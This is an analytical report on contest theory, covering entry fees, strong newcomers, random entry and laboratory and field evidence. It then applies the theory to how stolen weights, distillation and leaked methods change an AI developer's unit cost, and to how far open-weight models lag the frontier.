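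With a prize of 100, a fee of 1 and a unit cost of 1.5, ten contestants enter and Y is 60. Each produces 6 units at a cost of 9 and has an expected prize of 10, which leaves exactly 1 for the fee. Together they spend 90 on effort and 10 on fees, which uses up the whole prize.

A bigger prize does not change the participation cutoff when entry is free, but it draws in more contestants when there is a fee. If the prize rose to 400 and the fee stayed at 1, the share needed to cover the fee would fall to 5 per cent, and twenty contestants would enter.

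### What a strong newcomer replaces

A newcomer with a unit cost of 1 joins the ten. If the total stayed above 60, the marginal contestants' shares would be below 10 per cent and some would leave. If it fell below 60, others would join. The total therefore returns to 60, and the newcomer's share is 40 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent supports six marginal contestants at 10 per cent each, so four leave.

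The newcomer produces 24 units of effort, the same as the four contestants it replaces produced together. The four spent 36 on their effort and the newcomer spends 24, so total spending falls from 90 to 78. The next table adds two other possible newcomers.

| Newcomer's unit cost | Newcomer's share | Marginal contestants | Total effective effort | Spending on effort | Fees | Newcomer's payoff after its fee |
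|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | | 10 | 60 | 90 | 10 | |
| 1.33 | 20% | 8 | 60 | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 40% | 6 | 60 | 78 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 3 | 60 | 48 | 4 | 48 |

The last three columns add up to 100 in every row. Any reduction in effort and fees goes to the newcomer, and the six survivors in the third row still produce 6 units each and just break even.

*Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2009) proves this neutrality result for a wide class of games in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and the total of all players' actions. The most that a marginal contestant can earn falls as the total rises, so it earns exactly the entry fee at only one total. A change in the strength of other contestants therefore cannot change that total, provided at least one marginal contestant is active both before and after.

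It follows that strong incumbents do not react either. Suppose A, with a unit cost of 1, is already competing against six marginal contestants when a second contestant with a unit cost of 1 enters. Four of the six leave, and A still produces 24 units.

Anderson and colleagues apply the result to research subsidies, using a standard model of patent races in which firms pay a fixed cost to enter and then a running cost until one succeeds. Subsidising some of the firms speeds up innovation when the field is fixed. Once firms can enter and leave, the subsidised firms still do more research, but fewer firms take part and the total rate of innovation is the same as without the subsidy.

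Neutrality still holds when marginal contestants do not anticipate their own effect on the total. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2019) showed this in *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* by replacing them with a fringe of competitors, each too small to affect the total. They caution, however, that these models build in neutrality by assuming that everyone competes with everyone else through a single total. The results can be quite different where rivals compete mainly with their closest neighbours.

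### When the total does change

Neutrality holds only if strong newcomers are scarce. If contestants with a unit cost of 1 keep arriving, they eventually replace all the marginal contestants.

| Contestants with a unit cost of 1 | Marginal contestants | Total effective effort | Spending on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| 1 | 6 | 60 | 78 |
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 66 |
| 3 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
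| 4 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The first two newcomers add nothing to the total. The third drives out the last of the marginal contestants, and from then on each arrival raises the total, as it would in a fixed field. When there are ten strong contestants, they only just cover their fees and have become the marginal type. Cornes and Hartley showed that when the fee is small enough and every type is plentiful, only the most efficient type enters, regardless of the order in which contestants decide whether to enter.

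A single newcomer with a unit cost below about 0.17 also drives out every marginal contestant, because not even one could cover the entry fee by competing against it. If there is no other strong contestant, the newcomer then needs only a token effort to win, and total effective effort collapses. Without the fee, a weak rival would stay in and the newcomer would have to work harder.

The total also changes if the marginal contestants themselves become stronger. If all their unit costs fell from 1.5 to 1.2, ten of them would still enter and together spend 90, but they would produce 75 units instead of 60. The same improvement in only one contestant would not have this effect.

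#### Marginal contestants who differ

When potential entrants have different fees, Anderson and colleagues found that a stronger rival does raise the total. Suppose the ten marginal contestants pay fees of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. When the newcomer with a unit cost of 1 arrives, the three with the highest fees leave. The contestant with the next-highest fee stays because it can still cover its fee of 0.7, though it would have left if the fee were 1. The total rises to 60.9, and each of the seven remaining marginal contestants cuts its effort from 6 units to 5.3. The rise is about a third of the 2.5 units that the newcomer would add to the total if nobody left.

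#### Whole numbers

A newcomer with a unit cost of 1.25 would take a 25 per cent share at a total of 60, enough to replace two and a half marginal contestants. Three leave, because an eighth marginal contestant could not cover its fee, and the total falls to 59.6. Anderson and colleagues showed that when everyone responds to a higher total by reducing their effort, the shortfall is never more than one marginal contestant's effort, which is 6 units here. The lottery contest meets this condition as long as nobody contributes more than half the total effort.

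In a small field, who competes can depend on the fact that the number of contestants must be a whole number. With an entry fee of 1, a newcomer with a unit cost of 1.8 could take the place of C, whose unit cost is only 1.75, beside A and B if it committed to entering first. Total effective effort would then be 49.4 instead of 50.

#### Time to leave

Marginal contestants leave only when doing so saves them the fee, for example when a lease comes up for renewal. Until then, the newcomer with a unit cost of 1 competes against all ten, and total effort is 62.5. Each of the ten has a 6.25 per cent chance of winning and an expected gain of 0.4 after the cost of its effort. That is too little to justify paying a new fee of 1, but a contestant that has already paid still gains by staying. The total returns to 60 only after four of them have declined to pay again, so the results for a fixed field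 are the better guide to a contest that ends before then.

### Committing before others enter

A strong contestant gains even more if it can commit to its effort before the marginal contestants decide whether to enter. Because total effort stays at 60, each extra unit of its own effort adds 1.67 to its expected prize and costs only 1, so it wants to replace as many marginal contestants as it can.

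In the example, the contestant with a unit cost of 1 does best by producing slightly more than 54 units. A marginal contestant that joined alone would then fall just short of covering its fee, so none join. The strong contestant is certain to win, and its payoff after the fee is about 45 instead of 15. Total effective effort is about 54, lower than with ten weak contestants and no strong one. Gradstein (1995), in *Intensity of Competition, Entry and Entry Deterrence in Rent Seeking Contests*, offered a similar explanation for why most contests have few participants.

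### Fees as part of the waste

When only a few contestants compete, their combined spending on effort is much less than the prize. Cornes and Hartley pointed out that something must be keeping others out, and if it is a fee that nobody gets back, total spending should include it too.

In a lottery contest between two identical contestants, each expects to have a quarter of the prize left after paying for effort. An entry fee just under a quarter of the prize takes nearly all of that. Counting only effort would then understate the waste, because effort uses up half the prize, while effort and fees together use up almost all of it.

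Effort and entry fees together can use up most of the prize even when the fee leaves entrants some profit. If exactly four identical contestants enter, the fee must be high enough to deter a fifth, which sets a minimum for the fees the four pay. When decisiveness, r, is 1, effort alone uses up 75 per cent of the prize, and effort and fees together use up at least 91 per cent. When r is 0.5, effort uses up only 37.5 per cent, but the total with fees is between 85.5 and 100 per cent.

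As the entry fee shrinks towards zero, more contestants enter, and their combined effort and fees approach the value of the prize. In the lottery contest, almost all of this total is effort. At r = 0.5, about half is effort and half is fees, because the number of entrants grows as fast as the fee falls. When entry is open, total fees can therefore offset the reduction in effort from low decisiveness, even if each fee is small.

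These totals apply to identical contestants. When strong contestants are scarce, a strong one keeps a surplus, as the newcomer did in the example, so effort and fees add up to less than the prize.

### Rivals who take part at random

In the models above, each contestant either enters or stays out with certainty. If rivals must decide without seeing the others' choices, they may choose at random whether to enter. *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2007) argues that random entry can reverse the usual effect of adding rivals.

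In a Tullock contest with N identical players, let r measure the returns to effort. If r is no more than N/(N − 1), every player takes part, and total spending rises with both r and N. If r is higher, the players would lose money on average if they all always took part, so each takes part only with some probability, p. Players in this second case are called "strong" because they all share high returns to effort, although no player has an advantage over another.

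A player who randomises must expect the same payoff from taking part as from staying out, which is zero. On average, then, the players spend exactly what they win, and since someone wins whenever anyone takes part,

expected total spending = V × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

For two players and a prize of 100, this gives the following results.

| r | Chance that each takes part | Effort of each one that does | Expected total spending | Chance that nobody takes part |
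|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50 | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 60 | 96 | 4% |
| 6 | 50% | 75 | 75 | 25% |

As r rises, each player takes part less often but spends more when it does, and expected spending falls. Adding players has a similar effect. At r = 2, a third player lowers each player's chance of taking part to 75 per cent and expected total spending from 100 to 98.4. As the number of players grows, expected total spending approaches about 92. The fall is surprising but modest at this level of decisiveness.

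In a research race, the chance that nobody takes part matters in its own right. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call the unclaimed prize a "lost treasure" and show that its expected value plus expected spending equals the value of the prize. Additional strong rivals therefore increase the overall loss when a discovery is worth more to society than to its discoverer.

Münster (2006), in *Rents, dissipation and lost treasures*, found a flaw in Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi's (2005) earlier two-player version of the argument. Under their proposed strategy, each player stays out a fifth of the time when r is 3. A player that always took part with a tiny effort would win whenever its rival stayed out, for an expected payoff of nearly 20. The proposed strategy has an expected payoff of zero, so it is not an equilibrium.

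It becomes one if the rules or the technology require a minimum effort, but only within a certain range. For r = 3, Münster's condition requires a minimum between about 26 and 60 per cent of the prize. A lower minimum leaves the low-effort gamble worthwhile, and a higher one rules out the effort the players are supposed to choose. The 2007 paper includes a minimum effort from the start, so the objection narrows the range of contests to which its result applies but does not overturn it.

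The result also depends on all players using the same strategy. With three players at r = 2, there is another equilibrium in which two always take part and the third never does, and total spending stays at 100. If players know in advance which of them will compete, they don't need to randomise, and adding another strong rival does not reduce spending.

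## Experiments and field data on adding strong and weak competitors

All of these models assume that contestants choose their best effort given what the others do. Economists have mostly tested this assumption in laboratories, because key data from real contests are often unavailable. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) note in *Experimental Research on Contests* that in patent races, wars and lobbying, researchers may see who won but not how hard anyone tried. Data on costs and abilities are also often private.

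In a typical experiment, each participant receives a sum, buys as many lottery tickets as they like for a single prize, and keeps the rest of the money. Spending equals effective effort when tickets cost everyone the same, as they usually do.

### How much people spend

Participants in contest experiments usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed a sample of these experiments and found a median excess of 72 per cent. Possible reasons include mistakes, misjudged probabilities, a wish to do better than others, and the pleasure of winning. In one experiment, people put in effort to win a prize worth nothing.

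In *Endogenous entry in contests*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) compared earlier experiments on lottery contests between equal contestants and found that spending ranged from about 30 per cent below equilibrium to more than three times the equilibrium amount. In the two studies with spending below equilibrium, participants had less money than the prize was worth, which may have limited their spending. But the studies differed in so many ways that Morgan and colleagues advise against attributing the variation to any one difference.

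Practice reduces overspending somewhat. In one experiment with groups of four, newcomers to the game spent 47 per cent more than the equilibrium amount, and experienced participants spent 11 per cent more.

### Adding equal competitors

The simplest test of entry adds competitors who are all equally strong. In the lottery contest, each contestant should then spend less, while total spending rises towards the value of the prize.

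Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, asked 78 people how much they would spend in contests of different sizes. Multiplying the equilibrium totals by the percentages Morgan and colleagues report for this experiment gives total spending as a percentage of the prize.

| Number of contestants | Equilibrium | Observed, small prize | Observed, large prize |
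|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 97% | 90% |
| 3 | 67% | 120% | 132% |
| 4 | 75% | 180% | 141% |
| 5 | 80% | 285% | 242% |
| 10 | 90% | 265% | 222% |

Total effort rose with the number of contestants up to five, much faster than theory predicts, and was slightly lower with ten than with five. Participants made their choices only once, so they could not learn from losing money.

In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (2014), Lim, Matros and Turocy gave 156 participants ten rounds of practice. In each round, a participant had 1,200 tokens to spend competing for a prize worth 1,000 against one, three or eight randomly chosen opponents. Each participant played in only one group size.

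| Group size | Equilibrium spending each | Observed spending each | Equilibrium total | Observed total | Best reply to what others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 500 | 662 | 211 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 | 121 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 889 | 2,934 | 0 |

Total spending rose with group size, as predicted, but individual spending did not fall. In equilibrium, going from two contestants to nine adds 389 tokens to the total, because the original two cut their spending by more than half. In the laboratory, the same increase in contestants added about 2,270 tokens.

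Lim and colleagues explain the pattern with models in which people respond to incentives but make random errors. Relative to the money at stake, the errors were larger in larger groups. After each round, participants saw their opponents' total spending and could work out what their best reply would have been. Those who changed their spending moved towards the best reply 65 per cent of the time in groups of two, but only 49 per cent of the time in groups of nine, which is no better than chance.

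Sheremeta's (2018) survey, also called *Experimental Research on Contests*, is more favourable to the theory. It reports that most predictions about the direction of change hold in the laboratory despite overspending, including the effect of the number of contestants. Morgan and colleagues' own experiment, described below, also found that individuals spent less when there were more competitors. The prediction that incumbents reduce their effort therefore has some support, but Lim and colleagues' data do not support the estimate that they offset about half of a newcomer's effort.

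### What overspending does to dropout

Overspending raises total effective effort, which lowers the participation cutoff, V/Y. This could drive out more weak contestants, depending on why people overspend.

If A, B and C, the incumbents in the running example, each exceed their equilibrium efforts by 72 per cent, total effective effort is 86 instead of 50. The unit-cost cutoff for a newcomer who cares only about money then falls from 2 to 1.16. A mid-tier entrant with a unit cost of 1.5 would do best to stay out, but a near-peer with a unit cost of 1 would still compete.

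Suppose A, B and C overspend because they enjoy winning, and so behave as if the prize were worth 172 instead of 100. If the newcomer enjoys winning just as much, the cutoff is still 2 and the predictions about who drops out do not change, because the size of the prize does not affect the cutoff when entry is free.

If overspending comes from mistakes, a weak contestant may also stay in by mistake. In Lim and colleagues' groups of nine, participants spent 326 tokens each on average, although a participant who knew how the others were playing would have earned the most by spending nothing. But some bid zero or close to it, and such bids were more common in larger groups, even though equal contestants all spend the same positive amount in equilibrium.

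The average participant's behavior is therefore a poor predictor of when a particular incumbent will exit. An incumbent might quit well before its unit cost reaches the cutoff or continue well past it, and the contest's formula can't be used to predict which.

### When people choose whether to enter

To test entry, Morgan and colleagues divided 102 students into groups of six for 50 rounds. In each round, a student could take a safe payment of 10 points or enter a lottery contest in which they could spend up to 100 points. The prize was 50 points in some groups and 200 in others.

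Giving up the safe payment works like paying an entry fee of 10. People should enter only while a contestant's expected payoff is at least 10, so the small prize should attract two entrants and the large one four.

On average, 2.5 students entered for the small prize in the second half of the experiment, and 3.7 for the large one. Over the whole experiment, contestants for the small prize earned about 5 per cent less than those who took the safe payment, while contestants for the large prize earned about 10 per cent more. This means too many students entered for the small prize and too few for the large one.

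Students could see how many others in their group had already entered and were generally less likely to join a crowded contest. In contests for the small prize that ended with two entrants, the second often waited until the last moment to enter. If several students wait like this, they cannot react to each other, which may be one reason too many entered.

Overspending shrank with experience. In two-person contests for the small prize, it fell from 172 per cent in the first ten rounds to 41 per cent in the last ten. In three- and four-person contests for the large prize, average spending was almost exactly at equilibrium by the end. Individual bids varied so much, however, that contestants for the large prize still spent more in total than it was worth in almost a fifth of the last ten rounds.

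The students' average earnings also give total spending, because the students must have spent whatever part of the prize they did not keep. The next table shows the totals for the second half of the experiment, leaving out contest sizes that rarely occurred.

| Prize | Entrants | Equilibrium total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 25 | 35 |
| 50 | 3 | 33 | 41 |
| 50 | 4 | 38 | 48 |
| 200 | 3 | 133 | 133 |
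| 200 | 4 | 150 | 136 |
| 200 | 5 | 160 | 117 |

For the small prize, more entrants meant more total spending. For the large prize, a fourth entrant made hardly any difference, and contests with five entrants had a lower total than contests with three. The fifth entrant may not have caused that drop, because students chose whether to enter, and those in five-person contests may have been more cautious spenders than those in three-person contests. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the group size themselves.

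Anderson and Stafford found that both unequal costs and an entry fee reduced participation, as predicted, but far fewer people took part than the theory implied. This supports the idea that high-cost contestants stay out, but gives less reason to trust the exact cutoff, particularly as Morgan and colleagues' small prize attracted more entrants than predicted.

### Unequal rivals in the laboratory

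Unequal contestants tend to try less hard than equal ones, which economists call the "discouragement effect". The weaker contestant sees little chance of winning and makes less effort, so the stronger one can make less effort too. Across the experiments that Chowdhury and colleagues survey, the effect is larger for weaker contestants.

Discouragement can also arise between people who begin as equals. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports an experiment with two rounds of bidding. In equilibrium, some participants would have bid a total of zero as often as a total equal to a set cutoff, but zeros were substantially more common. About one total bid in ten also exceeded the prize, which no equilibrium strategy allows. Giving up too readily and bidding too much seem to go together, as they did in Lim and colleagues' larger groups.

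The evidence on total spending fits the theory less well. In theory, contestants with different unit costs should spend less in total than the same number of contestants with equal costs. Anderson and Stafford found no general fall in spending when costs were unequal. *Heterogeneity in Rent-Seeking Contests with Multiple Stages* (2013) studied elimination contests, in which the winners of one stage compete in the next, and found that cost differences raised spending.

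If real contestants do not spend less in lopsided contests, a very strong entrant may raise total spending as well as effective effort.

#### Adding one strong bidder

Fehr and Schmid (2018), in *Exclusion in all-pay auctions*, come closest to testing the arrival of a strong competitor. Each group had one strong bidder and two weaker ones, and all three knew how much the others valued the prize. Fehr and Schmid randomly varied whether the strong bidder took part and compared total bids in the two cases.

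By the exclusion principle, leaving out the strongest bidder should have raised total effort. It did not, because the strongest bidders were willing to give up much of the gain they could have expected.

The theoretical result is fragile. In the earlier example, a bidder who values the prize at 300 joins two who value it at 100 and 95, and total bids fall from 92.6 to 66.7. The fall requires the strong bidder to randomise, bidding 50 on average and sometimes losing. But against rivals who play their equilibrium strategies, the strong bidder could bid 100 every time, win for certain and expect the same gain. A strong bidder who dislikes losing might therefore always bid 100, which would raise total bids to at least 100.

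Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, added a buyer to contests for a monopoly-like privilege, who bids to defend what the other contestants are trying to capture. The buyer's presence reduced the social cost of the contest, as predicted, though it remained above the equilibrium level. Social cost differs from total spending, so this result does not mean that the buyer made the rivals spend less. Davis and Reilly also confirmed that contestants use up more of the prize in all-pay auctions than in lotteries.

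#### The missing experiment

None of these studies adds one competitor to an otherwise unchanged group and varies only that competitor's strength. Lim and colleagues varied the number of equally strong competitors. Fehr and Schmid varied whether a strong bidder was present, but they used an all-pay auction and did not compare the strong bidder with a mid-tier one.

In a direct test, an experimenter could give three incumbents the unit costs of A, B and C, and randomly assign a fourth participant a unit cost of 2.5, 1.5 or 1. The experimenter would need to record effective effort and spending separately, since the near-peer should add more to effective effort but not to spending.

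Such a test would need many groups, because random variation could easily hide the effect of a mid-tier entrant, who should raise total effective effort by only 9 per cent. In Lim and colleagues' three sessions with groups of nine, average spending ranged from 251 to 380 tokens under identical rules, a difference of about 50 per cent. The effect of a near-peer, at 23 per cent, would be somewhat easier to detect.

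### Darts players and other field evidence

In sport, researchers can study experienced contestants competing for high stakes, though they can rarely observe effort. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analysed 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020 by more than 400 players. Tournament draws randomly pair many higher-ranked players with lower-ranked ones, so the gap in ability between opponents varies partly by chance.

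Darts suits the question because players do not physically interfere with each other. A change in a player's scores therefore probably reflects how that player responds to the opponent.

The weaker player performed worse as the gap in ability widened, even when the gap was only moderate. This agrees with the prediction that a weak contestant puts in less effort against a stronger rival. The stronger player performed slightly better, most clearly in the first half of the match and among the very best players.

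The second result is the opposite of the 2s − 1 rule's prediction that a favourite will reduce its effort when its only rival does.

However, Brox and Goller measured performance rather than effort, and a player who tries harder may throw worse. One explanation they offer is that favourites choke under pressure in close matches. If so, a favourite might try harder against a strong rival, as the model predicts, and still score less. Their other explanation is that favourites work hard against weak opponents because losing to one would be especially painful. That would contradict the model, which does not include such regret.

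Darts has a built-in head start that also varies partly by chance, and it is the closest these data come to making a weak competitor stronger. The head start improved the weaker player's performance without harming the favourite's, and it helped more when the gap in ability was larger. Brox and Goller contrast this with a laboratory auction in which favouring the weaker bidder made that bidder less discouraged but made the stronger one bid less aggressively, so the total rose little.

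Favourites in darts tournaments also performed worse in their current match, and were less likely to win it, when their likely next opponent was stronger. Weaker players showed no such response. A future rival would have no effect in a single contest for a single prize, because the winner does not have to play again.

Darts resembles a contest for a fixed prize because the prize money is set in advance and one player advances only if the other is eliminated. It differs from the entry problem in most other ways. Each match has exactly two players, no third player can displace either of them, and both have already put in years of practice. Researchers can therefore use the data to test how favourites and underdogs respond to a stronger or weaker rival, but not how entry affects total effort or whether weak incumbents leave.

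Golf tournaments have a larger field. Brox and Goller report that Brown (2011) used the unexpected absence of a superstar from elite tournaments and concluded that the superstar's presence can make other golfers perform worse if the ability gap is large enough. This tests how weaker incumbents respond to one very strong rival, again measured by their scores. Connolly and Rendleman later re-analysed the golf data and disputed the effect, so the darts results are firmer evidence of discouragement.

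Outside sport, the effect of unequal ability depends on how people are paid. Chan, Li and Pierce (2014), whose work Brox and Goller summarise, found that differences in ability among sales staff reduced a firm's performance when pay depended on individual results but improved it when pay depended on the team's. Under team pay, a stronger colleague raises everyone's pay instead of competing with them for a fixed prize.

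Gross (2020) studied commercial logo design competitions, which are closer to a research race because contestants produce ideas and the sponsor wants a good one. Designers learned from interim ratings how they were doing. Some competition made their work more creative, but very intense competition made it less creative. A sponsor of such a contest could gain from one strong entrant and lose from several, even if total effort kept rising.

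## How far leaked AI technology strengthens a developer

A leak may lower a weak AI developer's unit cost enough for it to join the race. In the running example, a leak that cut a newcomer's unit cost from 2.5 to 1.5 would turn it from a laggard that stays out into a mid-tier entrant.

Leakage is the spread of a leading developer's technology to others through theft, copying from a model's outputs, or publication. It can greatly improve the recipient's current model while doing much less to lower the cost of building a better one. Unit cost measures the cost of further progress, so a recipient can look like the leader's peer at first but then compete as a mid-tier developer.

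### What each kind of leak provides

Training an AI model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, modify it or train it further, without paying for the original training or the failed experiments that preceded it. They still need chips to run it and people who know how to work with it.

A thief might obtain a laboratory's newest model, perhaps an unreleased one. Published weights usually belong to a model some months behind the leaders, and every rival can download them. They help weak developers most, because the leaders already have better models.

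A model's weights alone do not show a developer how to build the next model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Most well-known releases are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

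Leaked methods can help a developer build several generations of models, although it gets no finished model and must pay for its own training. An engineer who changes employers may know which experiments failed, how to prepare the data, or how to keep thousands of chips working together. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

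In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This mainly saves on data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and further trained one of Alibaba's models on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

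| Channel | What the recipient gets | What it still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A leader's model, possibly its newest | Chips to run it, and the data, staff and training for a successor |
| Published weights | A model that is usually some months old | The same, in competition with others who have the same model |
| Distillation | Training examples for selected skills | A model to train, computing power, and new examples when the leaders improve |
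| Leaked methods | Fewer failed experiments and less wasted computing | Data, training, and staff able to apply the methods |

A developer with stolen or published weights can also use its own copy of the model to generate as many training examples as its chips allow. A distiller that relies on someone else's service can lose access. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that in early results its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

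### Allegations and findings about distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model without permission, and most of the figures come from companies that consider themselves victims.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee. Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April, described the result as near-frontier models built "without costly innovation".

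The alleged numbers then grew. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory between April and June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million for May to July. Anthropic counted over different periods for different companies, so its figures are a poor guide to which company copied most.

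On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from US AI models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day, and a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

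Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. The documents show, independently of the accusers, that the practice is common, but they do not confirm the number of exchanges that Anthropic alleges.

It is harder to establish how much distillation strengthens a developer, because a count of exchanges does not measure what a model learned from them. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and the published figures are not enough to tell which view is right.

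Sources agree more about the limits of distillation. Anthropic claims that it gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but that doing it at scale still takes advanced chips. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

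Anthropic's account of MiniMax's alleged campaign illustrates that dependence. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If so, examples from the older model had by then lost much of their value.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure the gap between leaders and followers mostly by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. This comparison is an imperfect measure of the effect of leakage, because some open-weight developers may owe little to leaks and some followers keep their weights closed.

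The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, or six months if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than that of the model it is catching up with. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

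Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that several major open-weight releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the model had not changed in those 29 days. A developer that downloaded it and did no further work would fall another day behind each day.

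Open-weight models show a similar lag behind frontier models in cyber capability, meaning skill at tasks such as finding flaws in software. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at the upper end of the newer range.

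The choice of test matters more than the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
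| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| The Decoder | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. A follower therefore looks closest to the leader on the tests that are easiest to quote. In an April 2026 memo on distillation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that foreign developers could release much cheaper products that seem to match American ones on "select benchmarks", ASIS International reports.

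Another reason these figures probably understate the gap is that the indexes can compare only models that outsiders can test, and leading laboratories do not always release their strongest models. A thief who took an unreleased model might therefore gain more than the public lag suggests.

### From a leak to a unit cost

To turn a leak into a unit cost, split the cost of one unit of progress into its inputs. Let w be an input's part of the total cost and f the fraction of that input's cost that the leak removes. Adding up w × f over all the inputs gives

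new unit cost = old unit cost × (1 − sum of w × f)

Suppose a newcomer, D, has a unit cost of 2.5, made up of 1.5 for computing power, 0.6 for staff and experiments, and 0.4 for data. These numbers are invented because developers do not publish such a breakdown. Suppose also that distillation removes three quarters of the data cost, and that leaked methods remove half the cost of staff and experiments and a fifth of the computing cost.

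| Leak | Computing | Staff and experiments | Data | D's unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Distillation | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Leaked methods | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Everything except computing becomes free | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Distillation alone leaves D above the cutoff of 2, so D still does not compete. Leaked methods bring it just inside, and the two together make it a mid-tier entrant. In the last row, a leak more generous than any real one leaves D's unit cost at 1.5, because D still pays for computing. To match A at 1, it would also have to cut its computing cost by a third. (The formula assumes that D keeps using the inputs in the same proportions. If it can replace computing with cheap data, its unit cost will fall further.)

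The table omits stolen weights because their main benefit is a one-off gain in capability. Suppose a theft puts D level with A today, but D's unit cost is 1.5 from then on. In the equilibrium with A, B and C, D produces 9.9 units of effective effort and A produces 24.8. If those amounts are a year's progress, D ends the year where A was about seven months earlier. D falls behind partly because each unit of progress costs it more and partly because it spends less (14.9 against A's 24.8), since it has a smaller chance of winning.

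Real followers have fallen behind far more slowly than that. The average lag Epoch AI reports grew by only about a month from one period to the next, so open-weight developers as a group have advanced almost as fast as the leaders. Either their own costs of progress are close to the leaders' or they keep getting new help from the leaders' work. Mozilla's observation that the gap resets with every release cycle fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

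The difference matters because a follower may face two unit costs, a low one for reaching a level that a leader has already passed and a higher one for going beyond it. Epoch AI's data contain a possible example. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train, though it labels that estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 may have needed less computation because of distillation, better methods that Moonshot AI developed itself, or tuning for the tests, and the comparison cannot distinguish among these explanations.

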